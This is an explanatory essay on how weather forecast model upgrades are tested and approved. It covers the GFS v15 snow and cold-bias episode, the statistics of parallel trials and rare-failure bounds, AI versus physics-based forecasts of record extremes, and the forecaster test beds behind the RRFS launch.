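The developers calculated snow on the ground from the frozen share of the precipitation, gave each type of cloud and rain particle its own properties in the radiation calculation, and corrected the setting for humidity over ice. They then reran the winter from mid-December 2018 and part of the 2018 hurricane season. The changes reduced both faults considerably, especially in the first four days, and the model kept its other advantages. Gross warned in March that the model was still too cold and still produced too much snow further ahead.

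The corrected model entered the public live run on 22 April 2019 (Gross, 2019, *Update to GFS v15 parallel on nomads*). The stability test ran from 3 May to 1 June, according to NOAA's timeline. The model, now numbered 15.1, went into service on 12 June. NCEP planned to keep version 14 running beside it until the end of September (Gross, 2019, *Upgrade to the GFS to V15.1*).

Under this schedule, users never saw the corrected model on live winter weather before the switch, and the old model was due to stop before the next winter began. The developers had rerun only one winter with all three changes, the one that had exposed the faults, so the rerun was a weak test of whether the repair would work in a different winter.

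NCEP disclosed weaknesses in the new model when it announced the switch. In the notice, *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to V15.1 Effective June 12, 2019*, Maxson (2019) acknowledged a persistent cold bias that grew with forecast length, and occasional excess snow in the medium range. Weather Underground noted that the old model still gave better hurricane tracks beyond day six. The new model raised far fewer false alarms about tropical storms forming (48% fewer in the Atlantic, by NOAA's evaluation), but it also detected slightly fewer of the storms that did form.

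### What the critics said

Mass was the most persistent critic. In April 2019 he wrote a blog post that he later attached to his congressional testimony, *A Task of EPIC Proportions* (Mass, 2019). He found it disturbing that the official evaluation had missed the faults, and he compared the case with Boeing's 737 Max because he saw both as systems rushed into use without enough testing. He also reported, citing contacts inside the agency, that only about three people at the modelling centre understood the new core in any depth. If so, NCEP was not meeting its own 2007 condition that its staff be able to understand and modify the code.

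The Boeing comparison goes too far. The aircraft carried passengers while it had the fault, whereas NCEP stopped version 15 before the public service relied on it, and Mass himself thought the pause was right. NCEP had also done a fair amount of testing, but Mass had a good point about what the tests missed.

Others were disappointed by how little the upgrade achieved. Neil Jacobs, then acting head of NOAA, told Axios that the US model would remain third in the world, behind the ECMWF and British models. Wasatch Weather Weenies' *global modeling systems upgrades* (2019), a blog on weather in the western United States, predicted that it would do slightly better than version 14 in that region but stay behind ECMWF's model. Jacobs defended the switch as a foundation for later improvements. That may be a good reason to adopt a model that is about as good as the old one, but later improvements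 do not help a forecaster who has to predict tomorrow's snow.

### Why live running found the faults

The simplest explanation is that the live run tested a different model from the retrospective runs. In August, the developers changed the scheme that moves air and moisture between grid cells because the model's hurricanes were too weak, and they reran only one of the three winters with the new scheme. They corrected the sun's angle in September 2018, the same month the retrospective runs were due to finish, on the 10th. They probably had not rerun even one past winter with both fixes. The live run happened to be the first long winter test of the combined changes.

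So rerunning an old winter with the final code would probably have revealed these faults without live weather. But Yang complained in a briefing that NCEP lacked the computers and staff to keep rerunning three years of past cases for each upgrade. When a full set of reruns takes so many resources, it is very tempting to treat a late fix as too small to need one. The live run had the practical advantage of continuing every day with whatever version was current.

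The season also mattered, because the live run before the October approval had covered only April to September. The July fix dealt with a problem in warm conditions, but its side effect appeared near freezing, in winter storms that did not return to eastern U.S. cities until after the approval.

The choice of scores is also part of the explanation. The 2007 list does not include snow depth. The rainfall scores measure how much water falls, and a model can get that amount right while turning too much of it into snow. For the global model, the listed comparison with temperature measurements stops at 48 hours, but this cold bias grew with time. The clause about "any other operational field" would have covered snow depth, but it helps only if someone checks that field in the right season.

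In Mass's figures from April 2019, the new model had an anomaly correlation of 0.881 for five-day forecasts at 500 hPa, compared with 0.869 for the old one. This was still the model with the snow fault, because the corrected version had not yet entered the live run. Its lead of 0.012 was almost exactly what the retrospective runs had predicted. Those runs were right about the large-scale pattern, but neither they nor the headline score indicated that the model would forecast false snowstorms for Washington.

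Forecasters found the problem because they looked at the output differently, checking snowfall maps for particular cities and remembering when a predicted storm had failed to arrive. A few such cases prove little, since every model sometimes predicts snow that does not come. These cases became convincing when forecasters in several cities reported errors in the same direction, and when Mass and then the developers found a physical cause.

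### Scores and judgement

Officials used judgement both to approve this upgrade and to stop it. In October 2018, they approved the model despite its poorer hurricane track forecasts because they valued the gains elsewhere more. In February 2019, they stopped it although its headline scores were still better than the old model's. In May they accepted a cold bias that they had reduced but not removed. Mass had wanted the agency to wait until the new model was at least as good as the old. Gross justified the switch by its "overall advantages", which is closer to the rule of "better on average".

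The February decision was the best supported of these, because the complaints pointed to specific faults that the developers could reproduce and explain. The October decision is harder to defend. The briefing that reported the model was too cold over Alaska also reported that correcting the sun's angle made the air near the ground slightly cooler. The scores for the mainland United States looked fine because they were three-year averages, drawn mostly from before that correction. Written thresholds might not have prevented the mistake, but a rule requiring a new winter test after any change to the physics would have had a good chance of doing so.

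NCEP later ran tests of this kind on version 17 of its GFS model. Thomas, Meixner and Sun (2025), in *Overview of GFSv17*, compared successive candidates over about three weeks of summer and three weeks of winter. After the developers changed how much sunlight snow reflects in the model, near-surface temperatures in the winter run moved closer to those of the model in service. This testing came before the official retrospective runs, when the model was still easy to correct. Version 17 will also replace the cloud scheme introduced in version 15, according to Yang (2026), in *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade*. That notice proposed a switch in October 2026 but set no standard that version 17 had to meet. The Weather Service would decide whether to proceed after reading the comments.

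## How long must a trial run to prove anything?

The early tests of version 17 covered about three weeks of summer and three of winter. That is long enough to expose a large fault in how a model handles snow, but too short to prove that a model is 1% more accurate than its predecessor, because forecast quality varies so much from day to day. Tests that short also cannot rule out a serious failure that happens once a year. Even a trial long enough to show whether average accuracy has improved can provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

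### Better on average

In ECMWF runs covering 2011 to 2013, the typical error of five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere reached 65 m in winter and sometimes fell to 20 m in summer. A new model tested in June would therefore look far better than an old one tested in January. Centres avoid this by running both models on the same days and taking the difference between their errors each day. This paired comparison removes most of the effect of the season and of whether the weather was easy or difficult to forecast.

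The daily differences are still noisy. Suppose a new model runs beside the old one for 90 days and its errors are on average 1% smaller, but the daily differences have a standard deviation of 8%. The 90 days are also not independent. A weather pattern that suits the new model may last for several days, so the second day partly repeats the evidence of the first. If r is the correlation between one day's difference and the next, n days are worth roughly

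n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent days. With r = 0.3, the 90 days shrink to about 48, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 8% / √48 ≈ 2.3%

The true change could be from a loss of 1.3% to a gain of 3.3%, so the gain is unproven. Because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 1% takes about 457 days. Even then, if the true gain is exactly 1%, half of all trials will measure something smaller and fail to prove it. Raising the chance of success to 80% would take about 930 days.

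No centre can run two models side by side for 930 days before every upgrade, which is the main reason centres add years of retrospective runs. These can cover 930 days as fast as the computer allows. An AI weather model needs little computing to run, so its retrospective runs are limited by the number of past years it has not trained on.

The 90-day trial still shows that a loss of more than about 1.3% is unlikely. A centre that wants the upgrade for other reasons, such as lower running costs, could decide in advance to tolerate a loss of 1.5%, and 90 days would then be enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It would suit NCEP's demand for "equivalent" hurricane tracks quite well, but someone has to set the tolerable loss first, and the 2007 criteria did not specify one.

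### How chance can look like progress

ECMWF has measured how often chance alone produces an apparent improvement. It ran its forecasting system over the weather of January 2011 to July 2013, then repeated the run with a different number of parallel processors. The science was identical in both runs, but tiny numerical differences grew into different forecasts. A third run left out one of seven satellite instruments that measure temperature at different heights in the atmosphere. Each run produced 1,885 forecasts.

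Over the whole period, losing the instrument made five-day forecasts about 0.5% worse, and the result was clearly significant. ECMWF then cut the period into 31 blocks of about a month, each containing 60 forecasts. A standard test detected the loss of the instrument in only five of the 31 blocks. It also found a "significant" effect from the change in processors in three blocks, although that change had no real effect. At a laxer 80% confidence level, that number rose to 13.

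The correlation between neighbouring forecasts was smaller in this experiment than in the example above, at 0.07 for forecasts a day apart and 0.15 for forecasts 12 hours apart. Even so, detecting a 0.5% change took 424 forecasts, or 212 days at two a day. ECMWF usually asked for about 360 at the time. Making only one forecast a day would reduce the correlation but stretch the trial to 327 days. To tell a gain of 0.2% from a loss of 0.2%, ECMWF would have needed around 3,000 forecasts, so small losses can enter a system undetected. These numbers also depend on the model. In later tests with a finer grid, the differences between paired forecasts varied about twice as much, which would nearly quadruple the required sample.

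Testing many scores at once makes false results more likely. A single test at 95% confidence has a 5% chance of finding a change that is not there. With N independent tests, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 46% for 12 tests. Centres look at far more than 12 scores, but many rise and fall together. ECMWF estimated that its usual scores for large-scale weather outside the tropics amount to about four independent tests per experiment. A team that tries three versions of a change is therefore running the equivalent of about 12 independent tests, and if it keeps whichever version shows a significant gain, it may be choosing at random.

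Something like this has happened in practice. ECMWF staff once had to repeat a set of experiments, each with 360 forecasts, after finding a compiler bug. The first set showed a significant effect on seven-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, but the repeat showed it in the southern hemisphere instead.

The usual remedy is the Šidák correction, which raises the standard for each test so that the whole set has a 5% chance of producing any false result. Twelve tests then need 99.6% confidence each, and the margin of error grows by 46%, from 2.3% to 3.3% in the 90-day example. The correction matters for losses too. Without it, a centre that rejected any upgrade with a significant loss on one or more of 12 independent scores would reject about a quarter of the upgrades that changed nothing.

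### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails on any given day with probability p, independently of other days. The chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the 95% upper limit for p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

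| Clean days | Highest daily failure rate still plausible | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 11 days |
| 90 | 3.3% | 31 days |
| 365 | 0.8% | 122 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 days |

NCEP's 30-day stability test cannot by itself rule out a model that fails every week and a half. A model that crashes once a month on average has a 36% chance of passing, and one that crashes once a year has a 92% chance. Counting four model runs a day as 120 separate trials does not help, because the limit per run is then about 2.5%, which works out to the same 9.5% per day. Even to show that 99% of runs succeed, a centre would need 299 clean runs in a row, which takes 75 days at four runs a day.

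NCEP's rule of restarting the clock after each fault also gives a bad model more chances to pass. Even if the repairs fixed nothing, a model that crashed once a month on average would still pass within three attempts 74% of the time. The test record should therefore include the failed attempts as well as the final clean month.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles later service. The stability test for version 15 of the GFS ran from early May to the start of June, when there was little chance of a snowstorm or an Atlantic hurricane.

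*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To show a 20% improvement with an 80% chance of success, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

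The report also estimates that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure its death rate to within 20%. Derek Jones, who works on evidence in software engineering, called the 400 years "just silly", pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report is about what a developer can show before getting permission for mass use, when there are no 100,000 cars on the road. Strigini is right about the report's question, but Jones's point matters once a service has begun. Weather centres can't shorten a trial this way, because a hundred copies of a model running on today's weather all face the same day and so provide little more evidence than one copy.

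### What earlier evidence can add

The best-known treatment of the problem, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), predates the RAND report by more than 20 years. It considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failure. This observer should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

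Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In test data from one command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

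Any strong claim about rare failures therefore has to rest mostly on evidence from before the trial. In one of their examples, someone who has tested a system for a thousand hours can claim a median time to failure of a million hours only if they already believed that figure before the test.

A Bayesian calculation can show how much the trial adds to such a belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert who makes a claim with some doubt attached. Here is an invented case in that spirit. An engineer is 99% sure that a new model will fail on no more than one day in 1,000, and will not commit to anything else. A conservative calculation treats the remaining 1% as pessimistically as possible, and assumes that in that case the model is certain to fail every day. The chance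 of a failure tomorrow is then at most

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.1%

Almost all of this risk comes from the engineer's doubt. A model that was certain to fail would have done so within 30 days. After 30 clean days, the most pessimistic assumption that still fits is a 1% prior chance that the model fails about once a month, and the chance of a failure tomorrow drops to 0.11%. Another 270 clean days would reduce it only to 0.10%, because the engineer never claimed a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the engineer had been only 90% sure at the start, the chance after 30 clean days would be 0.23%.

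So a clean month is worth more than the 9.5% alone suggests, provided that the engineer has good reasons for the original claim. One possible reason is a record of successful upgrades by the same method. If n earlier upgrades all succeeded and nothing else is known, the standard estimate of the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%, which leaves a one in 12 chance of failure. The estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure that resemblance for software, and a centre that replaces equations with a trained network would find it harder to defend than one that adjusts its cloud scheme.

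Changing a model in small steps helps for the same reason, because some of the old model's record still applies to the new one. Simulated tests can help too, and they have become much cheaper. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that it may then be uncertain whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks each test as a pass or fail is correct. Following good engineering practice is weaker evidence than many people assume. Littlewood and Strigini complained that users of IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, still could not agree on what reliability a developer could claim for following it.

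They never argued for a single numerical limit for all software, although others have often said they did. When the evidence could not show that a system met its requirement, they advised keeping it out of service or openly accepting a weaker requirement as a decision about risk. Weather centres can accept a rate of software crashes that would ground an airliner, because if tonight's run crashes, forecasters still have this morning's.

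### Record-breaking weather

Even a long trial may include very few extreme events. If a city has three heavy snowfalls during a trial and the new model predicts all three, the formula gives an upper limit of 63% for the miss rate, so the model could still miss more than half of such storms.

Researchers can get more cases by searching the whole globe. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest values for each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years most of the AI models were trained on. They looked for land cells that broke those records in 2018 and 2020. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast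 on these records.

Most of the AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model across all weather in 2020, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length, with the largest lead in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues think the models cannot extrapolate well beyond the weather in their training data.

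If forecasts are scored only on days when a record was broken, a model that predicted extreme heat every day would do very well. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule it out by also scoring false alarms and by selecting cases based on the forecasts rather than the outcomes, and the physics-based model still performed best.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* objects instead to comparing single forecasts. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained to minimise squared error, so each tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. A physics-based run simulates one possible outcome, so it can reach an extreme. For a fairer comparison, the paper scored two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's 50-member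 physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022.

This time the AI models did better. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A model can also do well on this measure by exaggerating, but the AI ensembles had better Brier scores too. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so it penalises false alarms. In three-day forecasts of records, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen 21% better. A simple statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14% and cut its share of completely missed records to 9–16%. A centre could therefore fix much of the problem with missed records without AI.

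AI's advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records exceeded every AI ensemble member and 62–63% exceeded every physics-based one. With either type of forecast, forecasters would have missed at least half of the station records.

It is hard to say what counts as a record, because the answer depends on the dataset. The study found 795,818 record-breaking cases in ECMWF's operational analysis for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble on some night-time scores for records when ERA5 replaced the operational analysis as the reference. The station results make the AI lead more believable, because neither AI model had trained directly on those measurements.

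The large counts in both studies also make the evidence look stronger than it is. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for several days, so neighbouring cells, like neighbouring days in a parallel run, are not independent. A year has far fewer separate heatwaves than broken records.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A service that published a single smoothed AI forecast would probably understate record heat, but a good AI ensemble seems to avoid much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same past weather. That was mostly wrong for heat in 2022, but it may still be right for hurricanes or extreme rain, which the later study did not test. Neither study included ECMWF's AIFS.

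#### Sets of chosen cases

Another approach is to collect important past events and run every new model on them. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) provides a shared set of almost 300 cases, with observations and scores that reflect the effects on people. McGovern, Mandelbaum and Rotenberg (2026), in *ExtremeWeatherBench 1.0*, argue that such a set is necessary because most evaluation covers the globe as a whole.

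A case set lets developers test a model on dozens of storms in an afternoon, in every season, and repeat the test after each late fix. That would have helped the developers of version 15. It also makes it harder to choose only flattering examples, which is a real danger when developers can pick individual cases. In a review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than the physics-based model on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of the same year.

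But a case set cannot replace a long run of ordinary days. If it contains only disasters, a model that predicts disaster too often will pass. The zero-failure formula does not strictly apply, because people choose cases for their importance rather than at random. Even with random cases, 30 successes in 30 floods could not rule out a failure rate of up to 9.5%, the same limit as for 30 days without a failure. Developers of AI models may also have trained on the famous events, or may adjust their models until they pass a public set. Case sets can therefore provide good reason to hold a model back, but they provide little evidence of how often it will fail in service.

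Since no practical trial can settle the question, Zhang and colleagues recommend that centres keep running physics-based and AI models in parallel. They also found that the AI models tended to fail on the same records, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, so a second AI model may be a poor check on the first. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

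## What do test beds find that scores miss?

In a test bed, working forecasters look closely at each forecast and can explain what is wrong with it, but a test bed lasts only a few weeks, so it cannot show how often a model will fail. A well-documented example is the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), the US regional model that entered service in November 2026. By 2018, test-bed participants were complaining about the way its forerunners simulated thunderstorms. The developers did not conclude until the end of 2023 that they could not fix the fault, and part of it remained when the model entered service.

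### How two US test beds work

The Hazardous Weather Testbed holds a five-week Spring Forecasting Experiment each year. The Storm Prediction Center, which issues national outlooks for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes, runs it with a government research laboratory. Forecasters work beside researchers and model developers, and the group later judges each forecast against radar observations.

In *Evaluation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System during the 2023 HWT Spring*, Jirak, Clark and colleagues compared new and old forecast models in several ways. In some sessions, participants saw the models side by side and marked which was better for a quantity such as wind or rainfall. In others, the organisers replaced the models' names with letters, which makes people less likely to favour the model they know, and participants rated each forecast from 1 to 10. Participants also wrote comments, and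 the organisers calculated objective scores for the same regions to see whether the ratings agreed with them.

In 2024, the organisers of the Hydrometeorology Testbed's summer flash flood experiment wanted to know how rain forecasts would change once the National Weather Service retired its older models. In *2024 Flash Flood and Intense Rainfall (FFaIR) Final Report*, Trojniak and Correia explain that they randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group used the High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF), which combines several older regional models, and the other used its planned replacement, the RRFS ensemble. Both groups kept the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an hourly updated model that forecasters rely on heavily for thunderstorms.

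Participants drew a map of flash flood risk for the day and wrote short messages about the main threats. They also rated the previous day's forecasts from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In another exercise, they predicted the heaviest six-hour rainfall in a chosen region, where it would fall, and how likely it was to exceed various amounts. Half of them had to do this without one of their usual tools, which makes the exercise closer to a real switch than the ratings are.

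### What the forecasters noticed

One finding from 2024 concerned a rainfall map that forecasters use as a reasonable worst case. The old ensemble's version predicted two inches (50 mm) or more in a day between 2 and 2.5 times as often as such rain fell. In its morning run, the new ensemble's version did so only 1.25 times as often, and it predicted smaller amounts too rarely. The new map therefore had a better frequency bias at two inches. Trojniak and Correia found the statistics promising but worried that a forecaster who expected the map to err on the high side could now mistake a middling forecast for the worst case.

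Accuracy scores also leave out forecasts that never arrive. On nine of the experiment's 25 days, the new ensemble was incomplete, often because one or more of its members had failed, so the organisers had to use past cases. By the end they had run out of suitable ones. On one day, they had to ask participants to forecast weather that was already happening, without looking at the radar.

Participants were also troubled by how much the RRFS changed from one run to the next. The morning (12 UTC) runs were often good, but earlier runs for the same event were often poor. One participant called two of them "awful; just awful". Forecasters pointed out that poor earlier runs would give them less time to warn people. An average score over all runs would hide the problem, but separate scores for each run do show it.

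The experiment also exposed errors in the observations. The radar-based rainfall estimates contained false peaks, mostly near new wind farms in Texas and Nebraska, so an accurate forecast could look too dry there.

Problems like these can usually be scored once someone has noticed them, but forecasters can find them without knowing beforehand what to measure, as they did with the false snowstorms in version 15 of the GFS.

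### What the ratings missed

Sometimes scores reveal a fault that forecasters overlook. In the 2019 flash flood experiment, participants rated two early versions of the new model about as highly as the HRRR. Objective scores showed that both versions predicted heavy rain far too often, an even worse excess than that of the detailed version of the NAM, a model due to retire. Participants regularly mentioned the NAM's reputation for this fault, so they may have been watching for it in the NAM but not in the new model.

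Ratings also depend on the weather and on who takes part. The spring of 2023 brought less severe weather than usual, and many of the storms formed in conditions that made the new model's main fault worse, so the weather probably caused some of the drop in its ratings from 2022 to 2023. Participants preferred one version of an experimental rainfall average in 2023 and another in 2024, and Trojniak and Correia thought this was likely because the weather and the participants were different.

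On most days, the flash flood organisers used only two of the four available periods for rating because participants grew tired of surveys. The organisers usually picked interesting or difficult periods, so the ratings are weak evidence about ordinary days. Blinding was also imperfect, because the new model's storms were often unusually round and symmetrical, and an experienced participant could perhaps recognise them without a label.

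### Storms that were too strong

In 2016, NOAA chose the FV3 core, which later went into version 15 of the GFS, as the basis for its future models. Developers then set out to build a single regional system on it to replace the many existing ones. The spring experiment first tried FV3 at the fine scale needed for thunderstorms in 2017, after NOAA had chosen it. Carley, Alexander and colleagues (2023) describe what followed in *Mitigation Efforts to Address Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) v1 Dynamical Core*. Their criticism of the model is more convincing because they include its developers as well as test-bed staff.

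In the first year, participants often rated FV3 forecasts about as highly as those of the models in service, although FV3's objective scores were lower. In 2018, one version produced storms that were too strong and too widespread, and all the versions performed clearly worse than the HRRR. Complaints about overly intense storms continued in 2019.

The 2020 flash flood experiment showed the fault at its most troublesome. On days with scattered "popcorn" showers, the FV3 models predicted more than three inches of rain an hour from nearly every shower. One participant said this "makes it hard to distinguish between everyday storms and more organized threats."

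The next year, the organisers looked at peak rain rates. The average maximum was around 8 inches (200 mm) an hour in both the radar-based estimates and the HRRR. It was 20–30 inches an hour in one group of FV3 models and 35–60 inches an hour in the RRFS prototype. These rates are brief peaks, not hourly totals. The test-bed team said the developers had to address the problem before the RRFS went into service.

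In the spring of 2022, blinded ratings for the RRFS came close to those for the HRRR, and the RRFS ensemble came closer to HREF than any earlier rival had. But that summer the flash flood experiment found the model still producing the same isolated downpours, with some peak rates above 100 inches (2.5 m) an hour. The spring ratings alone gave too favourable a view of the model.

The spring ratings fell back in 2023. The developers had begun to use radar data in the RRFS's starting state, and its one-hour forecasts now contained many false storms. Runs that started at 12 UTC did about as well as the HRRR, but those from 00 UTC did worse. HREF remained the better ensemble overall, even though most of its members were individually worse than the main RRFS forecast. Jirak and colleagues found that the RRFS ensemble was overconfident because its members were too similar.

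### Finding the cause

The developers tried many remedies. Running the rain calculations two or three times as often did not help. Slowing condensation reduced the excess rain only when it removed 40–65% of the condensation, and it made other parts of the forecast worse. A shorter time step brought some improvement, as did an extra scheme for deep thunderstorm clouds, which cut false alarms. But the storms that did form were still too strong and too large, and the model now produced too much light rain.

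They then compared FV3 with two other models in a much simpler test, a line of storms in uniform surroundings. FV3 again produced larger storms and more heavy rain. In *An opportunity to grow the UFS community and the RRFS*, Carley, Alexander and Wicker (2024) think the likely reason is how FV3 arranges wind values on its grid, which gives it only about half the resolution of the other models. FV3 also needs artificial smoothing to stay stable, which changes the rising air currents inside storms.

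The 2023 spring experiment provided a more realistic comparison. A research laboratory entered a model with similar physics to the RRFS and the same starting data, but with a core called MPAS instead of FV3. This model forecast thunderstorms considerably better than the RRFS did. Since the core was the main difference, the result was strong evidence against using FV3 to forecast thunderstorms.

In December 2023, Carley and colleagues concluded that the RRFS had probably reached the limit of what FV3 could do for thunderstorms. They estimated that rebuilding the core would take about five years and cost about $14.2 million, with no guarantee of success, while moving to MPAS would take about three and a half years and cost about $9 million. They advised NOAA to use MPAS for version 2 but finish version 1 with FV3, because it still offered benefits such as smoke forecasts and detailed coverage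 of all North America. They also wanted to keep the HRRR in service to limit the risk. The NOAA laboratory with the most expertise in FV3 did not respond to a request to review the paper, so the paper lacks a reply from the core's strongest potential defenders.

The original plan required the RRFS to be at least as good as the HRRR, the NAM's detailed version and HREF, by both scores and expert judgement. The RRFS did not meet that standard for thunderstorms. Keeping the HRRR meant version 1 no longer had to match it.

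### Launch with the HRRR still running

In the 2024 flash flood experiment, Trojniak and Correia blamed the extra cloud scheme for large areas of false light rain. They also found that the model often failed to develop storms in the evening and overnight. In weekly surveys, 58.3% of participants expected forecasts to become slightly less valuable after the switch, 4.2% expected them to become much less valuable, and 8% expected a slight improvement. Trojniak and Correia recommended the RRFS only for further testing.

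The official evaluation ran from 14 April to 30 June 2025 (Environmental Modeling Center, *RRFS/REFS v1.0 OFFICIAL EVALUATION*, 2025). Pyle reports that the RRFS was by then comparable to the existing models for most quantities, and useful for identifying heavy rain up to three days ahead. Storms in its forecasts still sometimes started too early or were too intense, and it predicted low cloud and poor visibility too often. In the blinded ratings of next-day forecasts in spring 2026, all the averages for HREF and the RRFS ensemble were between 5.89 and 6.23 out of 10. The new ensemble was roughly as good as HREF for severe weather, but these ratings do not cover everything forecasters used the old models for.

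The launch was almost two years late. In December 2023, the developers were aiming for early 2025. Two years later the expected date was about April 2026, and by June it was 31 August. The date moved to 6 October after the public test feed started late. Registry of Open Data on AWS's *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)* later listed 14 October. NOAA (2026) confirms that the model went into service on 3 November. The reasons for the last two changes are unclear. The rule about waiting for a quiet weekday probably does not explain the final delay of almost three weeks on its own.

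The NAM, HREF, an older ensemble called SREF and most of a group of regional models called HiresW were retired on the same day. The director of the National Weather Service called the RRFS "the biggest improvement to our regional weather models in years". NOAA's announcement also gave the RRFS's range as seven days, but the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026) gives it as 84 hours, or three and a half days.

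### Losing a familiar model

The forecasters who had asked for a storm and snow season with both models were used to a NAM that rarely changed. Gerard (2026), in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*, traces the NAM to a 1993 model and notes that its basic configuration had been the same for two decades. Losing the NAM "cold turkey", as one of the forecasters put it, meant giving up habits built around its output.

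One forecaster relied on the NAM's maps of moisture and rising air to predict rain and did not find the same detail in the RRFS. The National Weather Service replied that the RRFS predicted precipitation better on average, and invited specific examples. This reply only partly answered the objection, because the forecaster was describing a method that had taken years to learn. Another forecaster used a NAM text bulletin as "a poor man's sounding", a quick way to read conditions at different heights. The RRFS has no direct text equivalent.

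The agency said it refused the comparison because it lacked computing power and bandwidth. That is plausible, since it could not distribute the RRFS's full 3 km grid for North America through its usual public server and had already assigned the computing power that the retirements would free. Old models also need staff, and Pyle describes moving them to new computers as "a huge concern". Carley and colleagues counted 18 separate systems and regional versions that NOAA could retire even if it kept the HRRR.

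As a substitute, the agency offered public data from the development version, which helped forecasters who had followed the model throughout. But the developers were still changing that version, and there was no officially supported public archive where users could look up last winter's storms. Users could compare the final version with the old models only during the stability test.

The agency also admitted a likely weakness in cold-air damming, in which cold air becomes trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachians. Rain that falls into this shallow layer can freeze on roads and power lines. The NAM handles these events well. The agency had not comprehensively assessed the RRFS on them, but forecasters' impressions suggested that it was probably worse. The two test beds could not have answered the question because they run in spring and summer. The November launch came just before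 the first winter without the NAM.

NCEP could have made this comparison without running both models for a winter. It could have rerun the RRFS on perhaps a dozen past cold-air damming events and compared the results with the NAM's forecasts from those days. It did something similar for derechos, which are long-lived windstorms. When a user asked about them, the agency had no separate scores for derechos, so the Storm Prediction Center examined three from June 2026 and found the RRFS about as good as the HRRR. Three cases are few, but they are more informative than an average over all kinds of storms.

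### Did the test beds work?

The test beds helped protect the public service. Participants described the RRFS's main fault eight years before its launch, the flash flood experiment measured it, and the comparison with MPAS helped explain it. NOAA then kept the HRRR, which it had planned to retire, so forecasters who distrust the RRFS can still consult the older model.

They had much less influence on the design. For two years after the test-bed team's 2021 warning, NOAA kept the same core and still planned to retire the HRRR. The HRRR received no major upgrades during that time because its developers had moved to the RRFS. Its last major upgrade was in December 2020, and it will stay frozen until a future version of the RRFS replaces it, possibly in 2028. The RRFS version that entered service in 2026 still uses FV3, and NOAA acknowledges that this version may predict too much heavy rain.

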